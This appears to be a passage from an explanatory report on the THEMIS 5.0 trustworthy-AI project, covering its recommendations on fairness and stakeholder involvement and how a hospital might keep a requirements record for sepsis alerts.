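The evidence so far mostly concerns how the project developed its method. Fikardos and colleagues consulted 22 experts in fields such as AI, law and ethics, and worked with four representatives of a port, a media organisation and a hospital. CORDIS's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, the official report on the project up to March 2025, describes workshops and tests of chatbot prototypes. It gives the number of participants as more than 270 in one place and 188 in another. The real-world pilots were still to come. No published results seem to show whether the method made a system more trustworthy or helped people rely on it more appropriately.

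THEMIS 5.0 published 22 recommendations on 24 September 2026. Its *Policy Brief* (2026) summarises the main ones, which are that developers should involve users, employees and other affected people throughout a system's life, define fairness for each use case instead of using a universal score, and assess ethical, legal and social risks continuously.

Defining fairness for each use case is sensible, since a fair ranking of ships waiting for a berth has little in common with a fair diagnosis. Clinicians in the project, for example, wanted to distinguish real medical differences between groups from bias in the model. But an organisation could choose whichever definition its system already meets. Involving affected people reduces that risk if they can reject a definition, and discrimination law still applies whatever definition is agreed.

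### Recording users' concerns beside fixed requirements

In requirements engineering, a software team works out what a system has to do, writes it down and later checks the result. Fikardos and colleagues summarise recommendations by Ronanki and colleagues for using it to build trustworthy autonomous systems. Under these recommendations, the team identifies qualities such as safety, reliability and ethical compliance, ranks them with stakeholders' help and revises them as the work goes on. It also keeps each requirement traceable, so anyone can find out where it came from and what became of it.

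A hospital could use the same approach for its sepsis alerts by keeping one record for both kinds of requirement.

| Requirement | Source | Who may drop it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses can override any alert | Human oversight | Nobody in the hospital | Override alerts of every type |
| The system works equally well for patients of all ethnic groups | Fairness | Nobody in the hospital | Compare missed cases in past records |
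| Nurses can postpone an alert without the hospital counting it as ignored | Night nurses | Managers, after consulting nurses | Postpone 20 alerts and check the monthly report |
| Fewer alerts at night | Night nurses | Managers, with written reasons | Replay last year's data with a higher threshold |

The column on who may drop a requirement matters most, because it settles in advance who decides when users disagree with the list of requirements. Without it, someone can remove an interview finding from the developers' list of work without having to explain why. Requirements engineering doesn't by itself determine who may drop a requirement, and in an ordinary software project, whoever pays for the system usually makes the final decision.

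There is also little evidence that such a record makes AI systems more trustworthy, as the work that Fikardos and colleagues summarise consists of recommendations. Keeping a record takes time that a small company may not have. The main advantage of a record is that it lets the team see disagreements while it can still act on them.

Suppose the hospital reruns the system on data from last year's night shifts with a higher alert threshold. Alerts fall from 900 to 600, but the system misses 6 cases of sepsis that it would otherwise have caught. The nurses were right that there were too many alerts, but the hospital would still be right to refuse the change because patients would bear the risk. It could address the nurses' concern another way, such as by adding a second doctor to the night shift.
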